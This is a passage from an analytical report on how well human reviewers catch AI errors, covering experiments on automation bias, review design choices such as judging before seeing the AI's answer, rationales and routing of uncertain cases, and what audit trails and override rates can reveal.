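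*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) reports a better result with an assistant built on GPT-4o. Thirteen family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients and listed up to three possible diagnoses each time. The list included the right diagnosis in 62.3% of consultations without the assistant and 74.6% with it. At least one author is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant, and the doctors without it had no reference material, which made it easier for the assistant to show a benefit.

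The study also recorded what the assistant would have suggested in cases where doctors couldn't see its suggestions. When its main suggestion was wrong, the doctors' first diagnosis matched it 55.8% of the time if they had seen it and 38.8% if they hadn't. The 17-point difference could be due to chance (*p* = 0.09), but the 38.8% means that doctors often made the same mistake as the AI without seeing its suggestion. A reviewer who tends to go wrong on the same cases as the system will miss many of its errors even without automation bias.

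Training doctors to use AI does not stop its errors from misleading them. Sánchez describes a trial with 44 physicians who had all completed 20 hours of AI-literacy training. Those who received language-model advice with deliberate errors in three of six cases reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered advice. Since every participant was trained, the trial can't show whether the training helped.

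Programming allows a cleaner test because researchers can plant a defect and check whether anyone repairs it. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete six short Python tasks with an AI coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed the automatic checks in two, and passed the checks but contained a hidden defect in two. The researchers told participants in the instructions that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code.

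Of the 71 hidden defects with usable results, participants repaired 28, a catch rate of 39%. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence in the finished code at four or five out of five. Confidence was nearly as high after a miss as after a success, so a manager would learn little about reviewers' accuracy by asking how sure they are. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they succeeded and 5.8 minutes on those where they failed, although some of the extra time must have gone on the repair itself.

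*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that people who read through an AI agent's steps missed small errors with large effects. *The Decision to Verify* (2026), a study of people who used a chatbot to look up answers, found that those who trusted chatbots more were more accurate when the chatbot was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

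### Why the results differ

The Allegheny screeners most plausibly succeeded because they had access to other information. They had heard the call and could open the county's records to see the correct facts that the faulty queries had missed. The Zurich students had no such sources. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that the tool displayed a score without its inputs. They think that showing the inputs might have helped staff notice the fault sooner, but might also have led them to trust that summary and stop consulting the records.

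Expertise in the task helps too. In the programming experiment, beginners repaired 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, whereas experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. The Allegheny screeners had learned to make decisions before they had the model, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether staff hired later would do as well. However, Playford and colleagues had the impression that more experienced cardiologists were less willing to accept the AI's correct findings, although the difference was not statistically significant. Experts' confidence may lead them both to catch more errors and to override more correct findings.

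Reviewers who never learn which decisions were wrong have little chance to adjust. *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (Green and Chen, 2019) reported that members of the public who predicted loan defaults and defendants' behaviour with an algorithm's help could not judge its accuracy or their own. They didn't rely on it more when it performed better. The programmers saw their results after three tasks, and their catch rate then rose from 28% to 51%. They had also had more practice by then, and there was no comparison group that didn't see its results, so feedback may explain only part of the rise.

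Catch rates also depend on how often the AI errs, and experiments seldom reproduce real error rates. The supposed mammography AI was wrong in 30% of the test cases, and the coding agent produced defective code in two tasks out of three. Participants who had just seen the agent fail visibly repaired 12 of 24 hidden defects in the next task, but only 1 of 11 if the agent had completed a task correctly in between. These samples are small, and task order made no difference overall. But if alertness does fade that quickly, a reviewer who sees one error in a hundred files will nearly always be unprepared for it, and catch rates will be lower in ordinary office work than in the laboratory.

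Real stakes, on the other hand, could make reviewers catch more errors. A call screener who closes the wrong case may leave a child in danger, while a radiologist's mistake in an experiment harms no one. But the Allegheny screeners also had extra information, long experience and the authority to disagree, and the study couldn't separate the effects of these from the effect of real responsibility. Stakes alone are probably not enough, since the German bankers could earn money for correct recommendations and still didn't improve on the AI.

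Most experiments are also too short to show how reviewers change over months of use. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) examined 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 addressed changes in behaviour after repeated use. Users may grow complacent, tire of false alarms or learn when the system is reliable, and a single average does not show which of these happened.

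One observational study suggests that doctors' skill can decline after they start using AI. Sánchez reports that 19 experienced doctors in Poland found growths in 28.4% of the colonoscopies they performed without AI in the three months before their clinics introduced it, and in 22.4% of those they performed without it in the three months afterwards. Changes in the mix of patients could explain some of the difference. If the decline is real, though, the share of errors reviewers catch when a system is new will overstate the share they can catch later.

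## Which changes to the design of review help?

Supporters of human review often respond to low catch rates by saying that review works if an organisation designs it well. Researchers have tested several design changes, with mostly modest results. Some changes make reviewers accept or reject more of the AI's outputs without making them better at telling wrong outputs from correct ones. In signal detection theory, this is a change in response bias without a change in sensitivity.

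The most promising changes are to show reviewers the arguments on both sides, tell them about their mistakes, and concentrate their time on doubtful cases. The evidence for each is still limited.

### Judging the case before seeing the AI's answer

A reviewer who first sees that the AI system recommends refusal may read the file looking for reasons to refuse. One remedy is to hide the recommendation until the reviewer has recorded an answer. Psychologists call this cognitive forcing because it makes people think about the case for themselves.

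*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments on whether people should judge a case before or after seeing an AI's rating. In the first, 150 people in Spain read witness statements about three crimes and rated the probability of each defendant's guilt as low, medium or high. A supposed AI also rated each case, and its rating contradicted the statements in the third. Half the participants judged each case before seeing the AI's rating, then confirmed or changed that rating. The other half did these steps in the opposite order.

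In the third case, 66% of those who judged first got the answer right before seeing the AI's wrong rating, compared with 37% of those who saw the rating first. Most of this advantage disappeared once they saw the rating. When they then confirmed or changed it, 43% gave the right answer, compared with 34% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance (*p* = 0.26). Only 17% of all participants accepted the wrong rating, while about 45% changed it to "medium". The wrong rating seems to have left people undecided more often than it convinced them.

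The second experiment had 260 Spanish-speaking participants, clearer witness statements and nine cases, three of them with wrong AI ratings. Again, judging first improved people's unaided answers. But when the AI's rating was on the screen, 31% of those who had judged first handled all three wrongly rated cases correctly, compared with 30% of the others.

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tried the same remedy on a failing medical system. Their 48 participants, 18 of them final-year medical students, classified 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but it classified 90% of the first ten recordings correctly, 60% of the second ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last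 ten, the image on the screen also came from a different recording than the sound, a further clue that something had gone wrong.

Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. The AI was wrong about every recording in the last block and there were only two possible answers, so 58% was also their catch rate. In that block, those who judged first scored 52%, while those who saw the AI's answer first scored 65%. Each group had only 24 people and their scores varied widely, so a rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 2 points in favour of judging first to 27 points against it. The experiment therefore gives no reason to expect judging first to help, but it is only weak evidence that it does harm.

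Only six of the 48 participants volunteered afterwards that the AI had become less reliable, and 18 said so when the researchers asked directly about changes. Their average trust rating fell only from 3.40 to 3.03 while the AI went from nearly always right to always wrong. By the test that Jacovi and colleagues propose, little of this trust was warranted.

Their confidence in their own diagnoses fell by about as much as their trust in the AI, and it fell sooner. But the unaided answers of those who judged first did not get significantly worse. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that participants who disagreed with the AI doubted themselves instead of the AI.

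The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Agudo and colleagues found a clear benefit only in the answers people gave before they saw the wrong advice, and neither study found a clear benefit in final decisions. Several differences could explain why judging first looked slightly helpful in one study and harmful in the other. Heart sounds are probably harder to judge than witness statements chosen to point clearly one way, so the medical participants had weaker grounds for keeping their answers. They had also read that the AI was 96% accurate, whereas Agudo and colleagues gave no accuracy figure. The heart-sound AI was also wrong in its last ten cases.

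Earlier research is more favourable to having people judge before they see the AI's answer. Agudo and colleagues report that in an experiment by Buçinca and co-authors on the ingredients of meals, people coped better with wrong AI advice if they had answered first. They also report that participants in Green and Chen's experiment on pretrial risk were most accurate when they made a prediction before seeing the algorithm's. Judging first may help with some tasks.

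When a reviewer's first answer differs from the AI's, a benefits office could also send the case to somebody else instead of asking the same reviewer to reconsider. In both of the newer studies, people's unaided answers were better than their revised ones when the AI was often wrong. Agudo and colleagues recommend a similar approach, in which an external auditor or a committee settles the dispute, but they did not test it.

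### Effort, rewards and attitudes

Review software often makes it easier to accept an output than to override it. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested the effect of this extra effort on 2,784 online workers. Each worker checked ten greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables in company reports. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves, and they scored only the last seven, four of which were wrong. They randomly varied three things:

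- whether participants who marked a figure as wrong had to type in the right one;
- whether the first three suggestions were all correct or all wrong;
- whether the most accurate 10% would earn a bonus of £0.75, on top of the £1.95 fee.

Only the typing requirement made a clear difference. Participants who had to type corrections flagged fewer figures, so they missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures. They handled 68% of the suggestions correctly, compared with 66% for those who only had to click, but this advantage disappeared in the full statistical analysis.

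The paper treats the drop in corrections as a warning, and it is one for an office mainly worried about missed errors. But the AI in this experiment was wrong in more than half of the scored cases. If an AI errs in only 5% of cases, requiring a little extra effort for each override could reduce total mistakes by discouraging people from overriding correct outputs. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group flag errors and another correct them, so that flagging an error doesn't create extra work for the person who flags it.

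The type of error mattered much more than any of the three changes. Participants caught 82% of misspelt or invented figures and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules, although a tutorial had explained the rules and every screen repeated them. The mistake in the housing case is of this kind, because the payroll figures are accurate and the total is wrong only because of the rule about back pay. A reminder on the reviewer's screen might therefore help less than the office hopes. Participants also rejected correct work, and 79% of those without specialist knowledge turned down one correct suggestion that looked wrong to them.

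A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants had answered questions about their attitudes to AI and automation. Those with less favourable attitudes caught more errors and were more accurate overall, but they also rejected more correct figures. Choosing sceptical reviewers might therefore help when many suggestions are wrong, as four of the seven were in this task. When nineteen out of twenty are right, the harm from rejecting correct figures could outweigh the benefit of catching more errors.

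The bonus was small and few participants could win it, so its failure is only weak evidence against larger rewards. Beck and colleagues also think many participants may already have been trying their best at a difficult task.

### Explanations

A widely reported experiment with 228 evaluators, led by researchers at Harvard Business School and the University of Washington, found that giving reviewers the AI's reasons can make them more likely to follow its recommendation instead of helping them judge it better. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) describes all 228 evaluators as experienced, but according to the original paper, 156 were students or recent graduates.

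*The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which evaluators screened 48 entries to a competition for health projects run by MIT Solve, which funds social enterprises. They passed or rejected each entry while a timer counted down from two and a half minutes. Each evaluator worked under two of three conditions: without AI, with a recommendation from the language model GPT-4, or with the same recommendation and a written rationale.

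Evaluators made the same decision as GPT-4 in 54% of cases when they did not see its recommendations. Agreement rose to 73% when they saw the recommendation and 75% when they also saw the rationale, so the recommendation alone accounted for most of the increase.

Adding a rationale to GPT-4's recommendation had a clear effect when GPT-4 rejected entries on subjective grounds, such as overall quality. Evaluators working without AI passed 76% of these entries. A recommendation alone lowered that share by 20 percentage points, and a recommendation with a rationale lowered it by 32. When GPT-4 rejected entries on factual grounds, such as the lack of a prototype, the rationale made no significant difference. Experts and students responded to the AI's rejections in much the same way.

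More agreement would be an improvement if the AI's decisions were better than the evaluators'. The competition has no answer key, so the researchers used ratings by external judges. In the version posted in April 2025, evaluators with bare recommendations selected better entries than either other group. The later conference paper, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), reports that both AI groups did better than people alone, but that rationales brought no improvement over bare recommendations. According to the 2026 version quoted by Wright, rationales also "suppress productive overrides", meaning that evaluators corrected fewer of the AI's mistakes and rejected more entries that an expert panel would have advanced. In all three versions, rationales increased compliance but did not lead to better decisions than bare recommendations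 did.

Explanations did better in a medical experiment. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 published cases each. Radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw its answer with little or no explanation.

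Some of that second advantage may have come from better advice, since GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it wrote out its reasoning and 75% when it didn't. The reasoning also didn't make radiologists more resistant to wrong diagnoses: they adopted about 30% of them, compared with 25% to 31% when they saw only the answer. They resisted wrong diagnoses much less with a third format, which listed five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each. When the first diagnosis was wrong, radiologists adopted it in 63% to 80% of cases, so offering alternatives is not enough to make people consider them.

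Expertise may determine whether an explanation does harm. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) describes a *Nature Medicine* study in which primary care doctors and laypeople diagnosed skin conditions from images. When the AI was wrong, laypeople's accuracy fell by 21.1% with a written explanation and 14.6% with the answer alone. Doctors were harder to mislead. Explanations made them no more accurate than the answer alone did, but the doctors' confidence became a better guide to whether they were right.

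Explanations seem more useful when they include the case against an answer. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) found that the share of answers people wrongly judged correct was lowest when the explanation gave both the merits and the demerits of the answer. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) studied people who used AI to help report illegal online content. It compared conventional explanations with "evaluative" assistance, which presents evidence for and against the possible answers. The AI's errors reduced people's accuracy less with evaluative assistance, although the benefit varied with the type of error. People also took longer with evaluative assistance when the AI was right, and that extra time would add up in an office where the AI is nearly always right.

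A good explanation should also make an output quicker to check. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* reports that people are more likely to engage with an explanation if it is simpler than the task. The rationales in the MIT Solve experiment were about 200 words long. In the housing case, the reviewer could read in one line that the third month's pay was £850 higher than the others and that the applicant had attached a letter about it. He could check that in less than a minute.

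Designers can also change how they present the AI's certainty. *Calibrated Coarsening* (Dreyfuss and Hoong, 2025) proposes replacing precise signals with a few broad categories, using thresholds chosen to offset people's biases. The housing reviewer might see "uncertain" or "fairly certain" instead of 91%.

### Time, training and feedback

There is some evidence that hurried reviewers defer more. Beck and colleagues cite an experiment by Rastogi and co-authors in which people stayed closer to an AI's suggestion when they had less time to decide. In Beck and colleagues' own experiment, participants who spent longer on the task were more accurate after statistical adjustment. They caught more errors but also rejected more correct figures. The researchers did not assign anyone to work faster or slower, so more careful people may have taken longer.

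Neither experiment tested how many files a person can review properly in a day, because Beck and colleagues gave everyone ten tables and Lane and colleagues gave everyone the same countdown. A benefits office can at least calculate how many more working days longer reviews would take. A reviewer who handles 300 files in seven and a half hours has 90 seconds for each. At six minutes each, he could handle 75, and the office's 10,000 applications would take 133 working days instead of 33. The office would have to test with its own staff whether longer reviews would catch enough errors to justify the extra 100 days.

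The evidence on training is weaker still, even though the AI Act and the ICO's guidance both call for trained reviewers. The closest is *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), an experiment on résumé screening with biased AI recommendations. Taking an implicit association test, which measures unconscious stereotypes, before the screening could make people 13% more likely to choose candidates who did not fit common stereotypes. But a short test is not a training course, and the result concerns which candidates people chose, not how many errors they caught. The AI also influenced some participants even when they considered its recommendations poor, so a course that only warns reviewers about the AI's faults may achieve little.

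The evidence for giving reviewers feedback is stronger. The programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment caught more defects after seeing their results, although practice may explain some of the improvement.

Two of the newer experiments suggest that, without feedback, reviewers can fail to notice an AI's mistakes. In the emissions task, participants whose first three suggestions were all wrong reviewed the rest no differently from those whose first three were all correct. Some of them probably never realised that the suggestions were wrong. Most of Schlicker and colleagues' participants did not notice that the AI was getting worse. Neither experiment tested whether feedback helps, so feedback remains a plausible remedy with little direct evidence. At the benefits office, successful appeals would give reviewers some feedback, mostly about wrongful refusals, and seeded errors could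 give them more.

### Sending only uncertain cases to a person

Giving people AI assistance on every case may bring little benefit. *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings* (MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, 2025) describes disappointing results when economist Alex Moehring gave AI to fact-checkers and radiologists. An alternative is to let the system decide the cases where its confidence is high and send the rest to reviewers.

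Suppose the benefits office sends reviewers the 2,000 applications about which its AI is least certain, and these contain 300 of the 500 mistakes. As before, reviewers catch 41% of the mistakes and wrongly change 1% of the correct recommendations.

| Arrangement | Files reviewed | Mistakes corrected | Mistakes introduced | Mistakes left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review everything | 10,000 | 205 | 95 | 390 |
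| Review only the uncertain files | 2,000 | 123 | 17 | 394 |
| Same files, with a catch rate of 60% | 2,000 | 180 | 17 | 337 |

The office gets almost the same result with a fifth of the work, because the AI errs in only 2.5% of the other 8,000 files, and reviewing those would introduce nearly as many mistakes as it corrected. If the office used the saved time to check the uncertain files more thoroughly and raised the catch rate to 60%, it would do better than if it reviewed everything. Reviewers might also stay more alert, since 15% of the recommendations they saw would be wrong. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* tested, on 181 recruiters, a model in which people have less reason to make an effort as the AI gets better.

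All this depends on the AI being uncertain about the cases it gets wrong. The mistaken refusal in the housing case had a confidence score of 91%, so it might never have reached a reviewer. The 8,000 unreviewed decisions would also count as solely automated under Article 22 of the GDPR, and the office would need a legal basis and safeguards for them.

The best evidence from practice comes from MASAI, a Swedish breast-screening trial that found more cancers with less reading work. Software scored each mammogram for risk, and usually one radiologist read the lower-risk images while two read those with the highest scores. But the software also marked suspicious areas, so the trial doesn't show how much of the benefit came from routing and how much from the marks. A radiologist also still read the low-risk images, so the trial tested reducing human review but not removing it.

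### Adding a second reviewer

A second reviewer can look at every case or only at disagreements. MIT Solve normally has two people screen each entry independently and discuss it only if they disagree. Lane and colleagues did not compare this with using a single screener, and the other experiments on AI advice in this area mostly tested people working alone.

Checking only disagreements takes much less work. If the benefits office reviews all 10,000 files, its reviewers will override 300 recommendations, 205 rightly and 95 wrongly. Suppose a second person reads those 300 files and upholds 90% of the right overrides and 20% of the wrong ones. The number of mistakes left would fall from 390 to about 335. The second person would not see the 295 mistakes that the first reviewers accepted.

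This arrangement could also discourage people from disagreeing. Agudo and colleagues describe RisCanvi, a system that Catalan prisons use to estimate whether inmates will reoffend. If an official changes its rating, a different person must validate the change. Officials disagree with the system only 3.2% of the time, although fewer than one in five inmates whom it rates as high-risk go on to reoffend. The validation rule may contribute to the low rate of disagreement, just as having to type a correction made the emissions checkers flag fewer errors. But requiring approval doesn't always make overrides rare. Allegheny County's call screeners also needed approval, and they still overrode about a third of the flags.

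The second check could also come from another AI. MIT Sloan reports a proposal for "judge agents", language models that criticise the outputs of other models and raise counterarguments. A judge agent trained in much the same way as the system it checks may make many of the same mistakes.

The table rates how confident one can be in the stated effect of each design choice, not how large the effect is.

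| Design choice | Best evidence | Direction of effect | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge before seeing the AI's answer | Agudo and colleagues; Schlicker and colleagues | Better first answers, no clear gain in final decisions | Moderate |
| Require a typed correction | Beck and colleagues | Fewer errors caught and fewer false overrides; accuracy about the same | Moderate |
| Pay a small bonus for accuracy | Beck and colleagues | No clear effect | Moderate for small bonuses, low for larger ones |
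| Choose sceptical reviewers | Beck and colleagues | More errors caught, more false overrides | Low where the AI is usually right |
| Show a written rationale | Lane and colleagues; Spitzer and colleagues | More agreement on subjective rejections; mixed effect on accuracy | Moderate for agreement, low for accuracy |
| Show arguments for and against | *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*; *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* | Less harm from AI errors, slower decisions | Low to moderate |
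| Allow more time per case | Rastogi and co-authors | Less deference to the AI's suggestion | Low; effect of daily workload unknown |
| Train reviewers | *No Thoughts Just AI* | Fewer stereotyped choices; effect on catch rate unknown | Very low |
| Give feedback on errors | Dissanayake and colleagues | Higher catch rate, without a comparison group | Low |
| Send only uncertain cases to people | MASAI trial, for reduced review | Less work without fewer cancers found | Moderate in breast screening, low elsewhere |
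| Add a second reviewer | Calculation only | Fewer mistakes if the reviewers' errors are largely independent | Low |

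## What an audit trail of human decisions can and cannot show

An office that changes how its staff review AI decisions will usually look first at its audit trail to find out whether the change worked. A good trail lets an outsider reconstruct what happened in a single case, but it is much harder to tell from the same records whether the reviewer decided correctly, or thought about the case at all.

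### The fields that make a case reconstructable

The table lists ten fields an auditor would want for the housing refusal, in the version where the reviewer accepted the recommendation after nine seconds.

| Field | Question it answers | In the housing case |
|---|---|---|
| Input | What did the AI system use? | Rent, household and three months of payroll records, but not the letter |
| Model version | Which software, settings and rules produced the output? | A version that averages all payments, including back pay |
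| Output as displayed | What did the reviewer see? | "Refuse", 91%, "income above limit", links to the records and the letter |
| Other evidence opened | What else did the reviewer look at? | Nothing |
| Reviewer's identity and authority | Who decided, and could that person have decided differently? | A named official with the power to override |
| First judgment | What did the reviewer think before seeing the AI's answer? | No entry, because the screen showed the answer at once |
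| Time spent | How long was the file open? | Nine seconds |
| Final decision | What did the reviewer decide, and what took effect? | Accepted; the office sent a refusal |
| Reason | Why did the reviewer decide this way? | No entry |
| Outcome | What happened afterwards? | No appeal yet |

Published lists of fields overlap with this one. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed architecture for AI agents, would record the approver's identity and authority, the information presented, the decision, the time and any modifications. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026), a framework for finding gaps in compliance with the AI Act, checks for a missing operator ID and for logs with no link to the model version. Without that link, an auditor who reruns the housing application on a newer version might get "approve" and not know why the office refused it.

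The log needs two entries for the final decision, one for the reviewer's choice and one for what the system then did, because the choice does not always take effect. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a system can record a reviewer's rejection without blocking the rejected action. At the benefits office, a reviewer might override a refusal, and an overnight program might still send the refusal letter. A log of the reviewer's choice alone would make this look like a corrected mistake.

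Offices can also protect logs against later editing. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) points out that a tamper-evident log can show that nobody altered a record but still fail to establish the fact that matters in law. For example, the office could prove that the entry "accepted, 14:02:19" is genuine without proving that anyone considered the letter.

### Testing the records with a proof drill

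Many organisations will not know whether they have these fields until somebody asks for them. Verma and colleagues report that developers often regard documentation as time-consuming and optional. The Regulatory Review's *Effective AI Oversight Through Proof Drills*, by the technologist Kostakis Bouzoukas, proposes a regular exercise in which staff from several teams reconstruct one recent case within a fixed time. Bouzoukas suggests 72 hours as a starting point for some workflows. The file should contain

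- the input, the AI output, the action taken and any human edits, all with times;
- the system in force at the time, including the model's identifier, instructions and key settings, and the approval of any important changes;
- the main inputs behind the outcome and where they came from, in a form that an outsider can verify;
- the person responsible for review, the checks that occurred, monitoring data for the period, and the reasons for any later changes.

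In the housing case, the third requirement might expose the mistake, because a team that traced the £2,300 to its source could find the back pay. Bouzoukas treats a failed drill as a weakness to fix and retest, not as proof of wrongdoing.

The proposal includes a hypothetical example but no trial. A drill also covers only one case, which is weak evidence about the other 9,999, and unless the auditor chooses the case, the office could pick an easy one. Most importantly, a drill tests only whether staff can reconstruct a decision, so the nine-second refusal could pass.

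### Two reviewers with the same override rate

Managers often summarise an audit trail by its override rate because they can calculate it without knowing the right answers. For the same reason, the rate shows little about whether the overrides were correct. Suppose two reviewers handle the same 10,000 applications, of which the AI gets 500 wrong. Reviewer A reads the files and overrides 300 recommendations, of which 205 were wrong and 95 were correct. Reviewer B also overrides 300, but chooses them at random. Since 5% of the recommendations are wrong, about 15 of B's overrides will correct a mistake and 285 will introduce one.

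| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 3% | 3% |
| Mistakes corrected | 205 | 15 |
| Mistakes introduced | 95 | 285 |
| Mistakes left | 390 | 770 |

If *e* is the AI's error rate, *c* the catch rate and *f* the false override rate, the override rate is

*ec* + (1 − *e*)*f*.

Many combinations of *c* and *f* give the same total. With 300 overrides, the office could have between 200 mistakes left, if every override were right, and 800, if every one were wrong.

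An override rate of zero is more informative, at least in a large sample. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI systems that build and test software, argues that an operator who never overrides a machine known to make errors is not reviewing its work. This is persuasive after 10,000 files but not after 20, because at a 5% error rate, there is a 36% chance that none of the 20 contained a mistake.

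To tell A from B, an auditor has to establish the right answer in some of the files. Thirty overrides from each reviewer would usually be enough, since about 20 of A's would be right and only one or two of B's. Mistakes the reviewers accepted are harder to find. Among 100 accepted files, the auditor would expect about three mistakes from A and five from B, and the sample could easily fail to show that difference because of chance.

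The office also has to decide what counts as an override. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed record format, stores the AI's draft, the person's final version and the reason for the change separately, and marks whether the person kept the underlying decision. A reviewer who rewrites an unclear refusal letter improves the explanation without changing the decision. If the office counts that as an override, along with refusals changed to approvals, a badly worded letter template could look like a fault in the income calculation.

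### Recorded time and recorded reasons

A long review time is weak evidence that the reviewer read the file, since they may have been doing something else. A very short time is better evidence that they didn't, but averages can hide short times. If a reviewer spends four minutes on 60% of files and nine seconds on the rest, the median is still four minutes. The share of reviews too short for anyone to have read the file would be more useful to an auditor.

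A log of the documents a reviewer opened has a similar weakness. It can prove that he never opened the letter, but not that he read it or understood that back pay doesn't count.

Recorded reasons could fill this gap if reviewers wrote down their real reasons when they made the decision. Contestability's *Making review rights usable* describes a comment that the graduate student Kerry Thornhill filed in October 2026 on Colorado's draft rules for automated decisions. Thornhill asks for records, made at the time, of what the human decision-maker actually considered. A timestamp would show that a reason was added after a complaint, but not that a reviewer clicked "refuse" on impulse and then spent a minute composing a justification.

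The reason recorded for a human decision sometimes comes from the AI. In *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (2026), five reviewers checked AI-generated video advertisements with the help of AI "judges" that flagged possible faults. When a reviewer accepted a finding, the software copied the AI's category of fault into the reviewer's mark, and reviewers kept that category on 91% of such marks. An auditor who took these categories for independent human opinions would be wrong about most of them. The reviewers also accepted 75% of the findings about products, although only 46% of these findings agreed with labels that people had given without seeing the AI's work. Those people may have missed real faults, so 46% is not a firm measure of the AI's accuracy.

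A more detailed record can prevent this misunderstanding. For *Can You Undo It?* (2026), a reviewer rated how easily people could reverse the actions of 148 software tools used by AI agents. The record includes the AI's suggestions and shows that the AI proposed 139 of the ratings before the reviewer approved them in batches. The paper therefore does not present the ratings as independent human judgments or treat their 50.7% match with an earlier draft as a measure of accuracy. Readers could not have known to discount the ratings if the record had contained only the ratings and the reviewer's name.

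If reviewers recorded a judgment before seeing the AI's answer, an auditor could distinguish those who agree with the AI from those who defer to it. If the housing reviewer had first entered "approve" and then accepted the refusal, the auditor would know that seeing the AI's answer changed his mind. The office might also hide the AI's recommendation in randomly chosen cases while still logging it. Wang and Baiocchi note that researchers can record what a tool would have recommended even when nobody sees it. The decisions the reviewer makes without seeing the recommendation would reflect his own judgment better than a first answer he enters quickly because the screen requires one.

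### Outcomes that nobody observes

An office can often use outcomes to check only one type of decision. A later check may reveal that an applicant it paid earned too much to qualify, but a wrongful refusal usually comes to light only if the applicant appeals. If only 30 of 300 wrongly refused applicants appeal, the other 270 refusals will look correct in the log.

Bail decisions have the same problem, because a court can see whether a released defendant returns for trial but not what a detained defendant would have done if released. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) worked around this problem using records of 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city between October 2016 and March 2020. A points-based algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing court or being arrested again and recommended release or detention. The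 judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain, or 18% overall.

The method relied on the court's rota, which assigned judges to cases almost at random within each shift, so each judge saw a similar mix of defendants.

1. Some judges released nearly everyone, so their records show how almost the whole group behaves. From the pattern across judges, the researchers estimated that 14.7% of all defendants would miss court or be rearrested if the court released everyone.
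2. They repeated this for groups of defendants below different risk scores. This gave an estimate of the misconduct rate that the algorithm would produce at any given release rate.
3. They compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate, so a judge who was merely stricter or more lenient than the algorithm would not look less accurate.

On this measure, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and 10% did better. Of all the judges, 69% did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random, though this figure is imprecise, with a standard error of 14 points. On average, overrides raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points.

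An auditor could not have identified these better judges from their override rates. Angelova and colleagues found no statistically significant relationship between a judge's skill and tendency to override. Like reviewers A and B, skilled and unskilled judges overrode at similar rates, at similar risk scores and for defendants who looked similar in the data.

The study also indicates which records were worth keeping. The judges generally decided before the hearing, from a written report. Because the researchers had copies of these reports, they could separate the facts the algorithm used from the other facts a judge saw, such as a note about mental illness. The evidence suggests that skilled judges used these extra facts well, while for the other judges the facts mostly added noise.

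Random assignment mattered even more, because without it the same data were compatible with anywhere from 0% to 98% of the judges doing worse than the algorithm. A benefits office could assign files to reviewers at random at almost no cost, and its auditor could then compare reviewers without worrying that one had received harder cases.

### Overrides that may not be corrections

An override can also change the outcome. *Striking a Balance* (Assamidanov and Powell, 2023) studied parole officers in Georgia, who could override the supervision level that a risk score recommended. Powell worked for the state department that runs parole supervision. The study focused on 8,352 people whose scores were near the boundary between two levels, and used the random assignment of officers to estimate the effect of an override. Officers chose stricter supervision in 15% of these cases and more lenient supervision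 in 11%.

Stricter overrides reduced rearrests, and lenient ones had no significant effect. This result is more favourable than the one for bail judges, but it doesn't establish that officers picked out people whom the score had misjudged, because closer supervision might reduce rearrests for almost anyone. Lenient overrides may have saved staff time without doing harm, which the officers' managers could reasonably count as a success. In *Risk Assessment Overrides*, Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues studied another American system and found that federal supervision officers' overrides did not improve prediction.

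People sometimes override a prediction for reasons other than accuracy. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied judges who received risk scores when sentencing offenders. The scores influenced the judges, but the researchers detected no gain in public safety or fall in incarceration. The judges departed from the recommendations in systematic ways, which suggests that they had other aims. According to The Washington Informer, Virginia's judges diverted young offenders despite their higher risk of reoffending, probably because courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. An audit of predictive accuracy would count these decisions as mistakes, even if the judges understood the prediction. The log needs a reason field to distinguish disagreements about risk from those about what justice requires.

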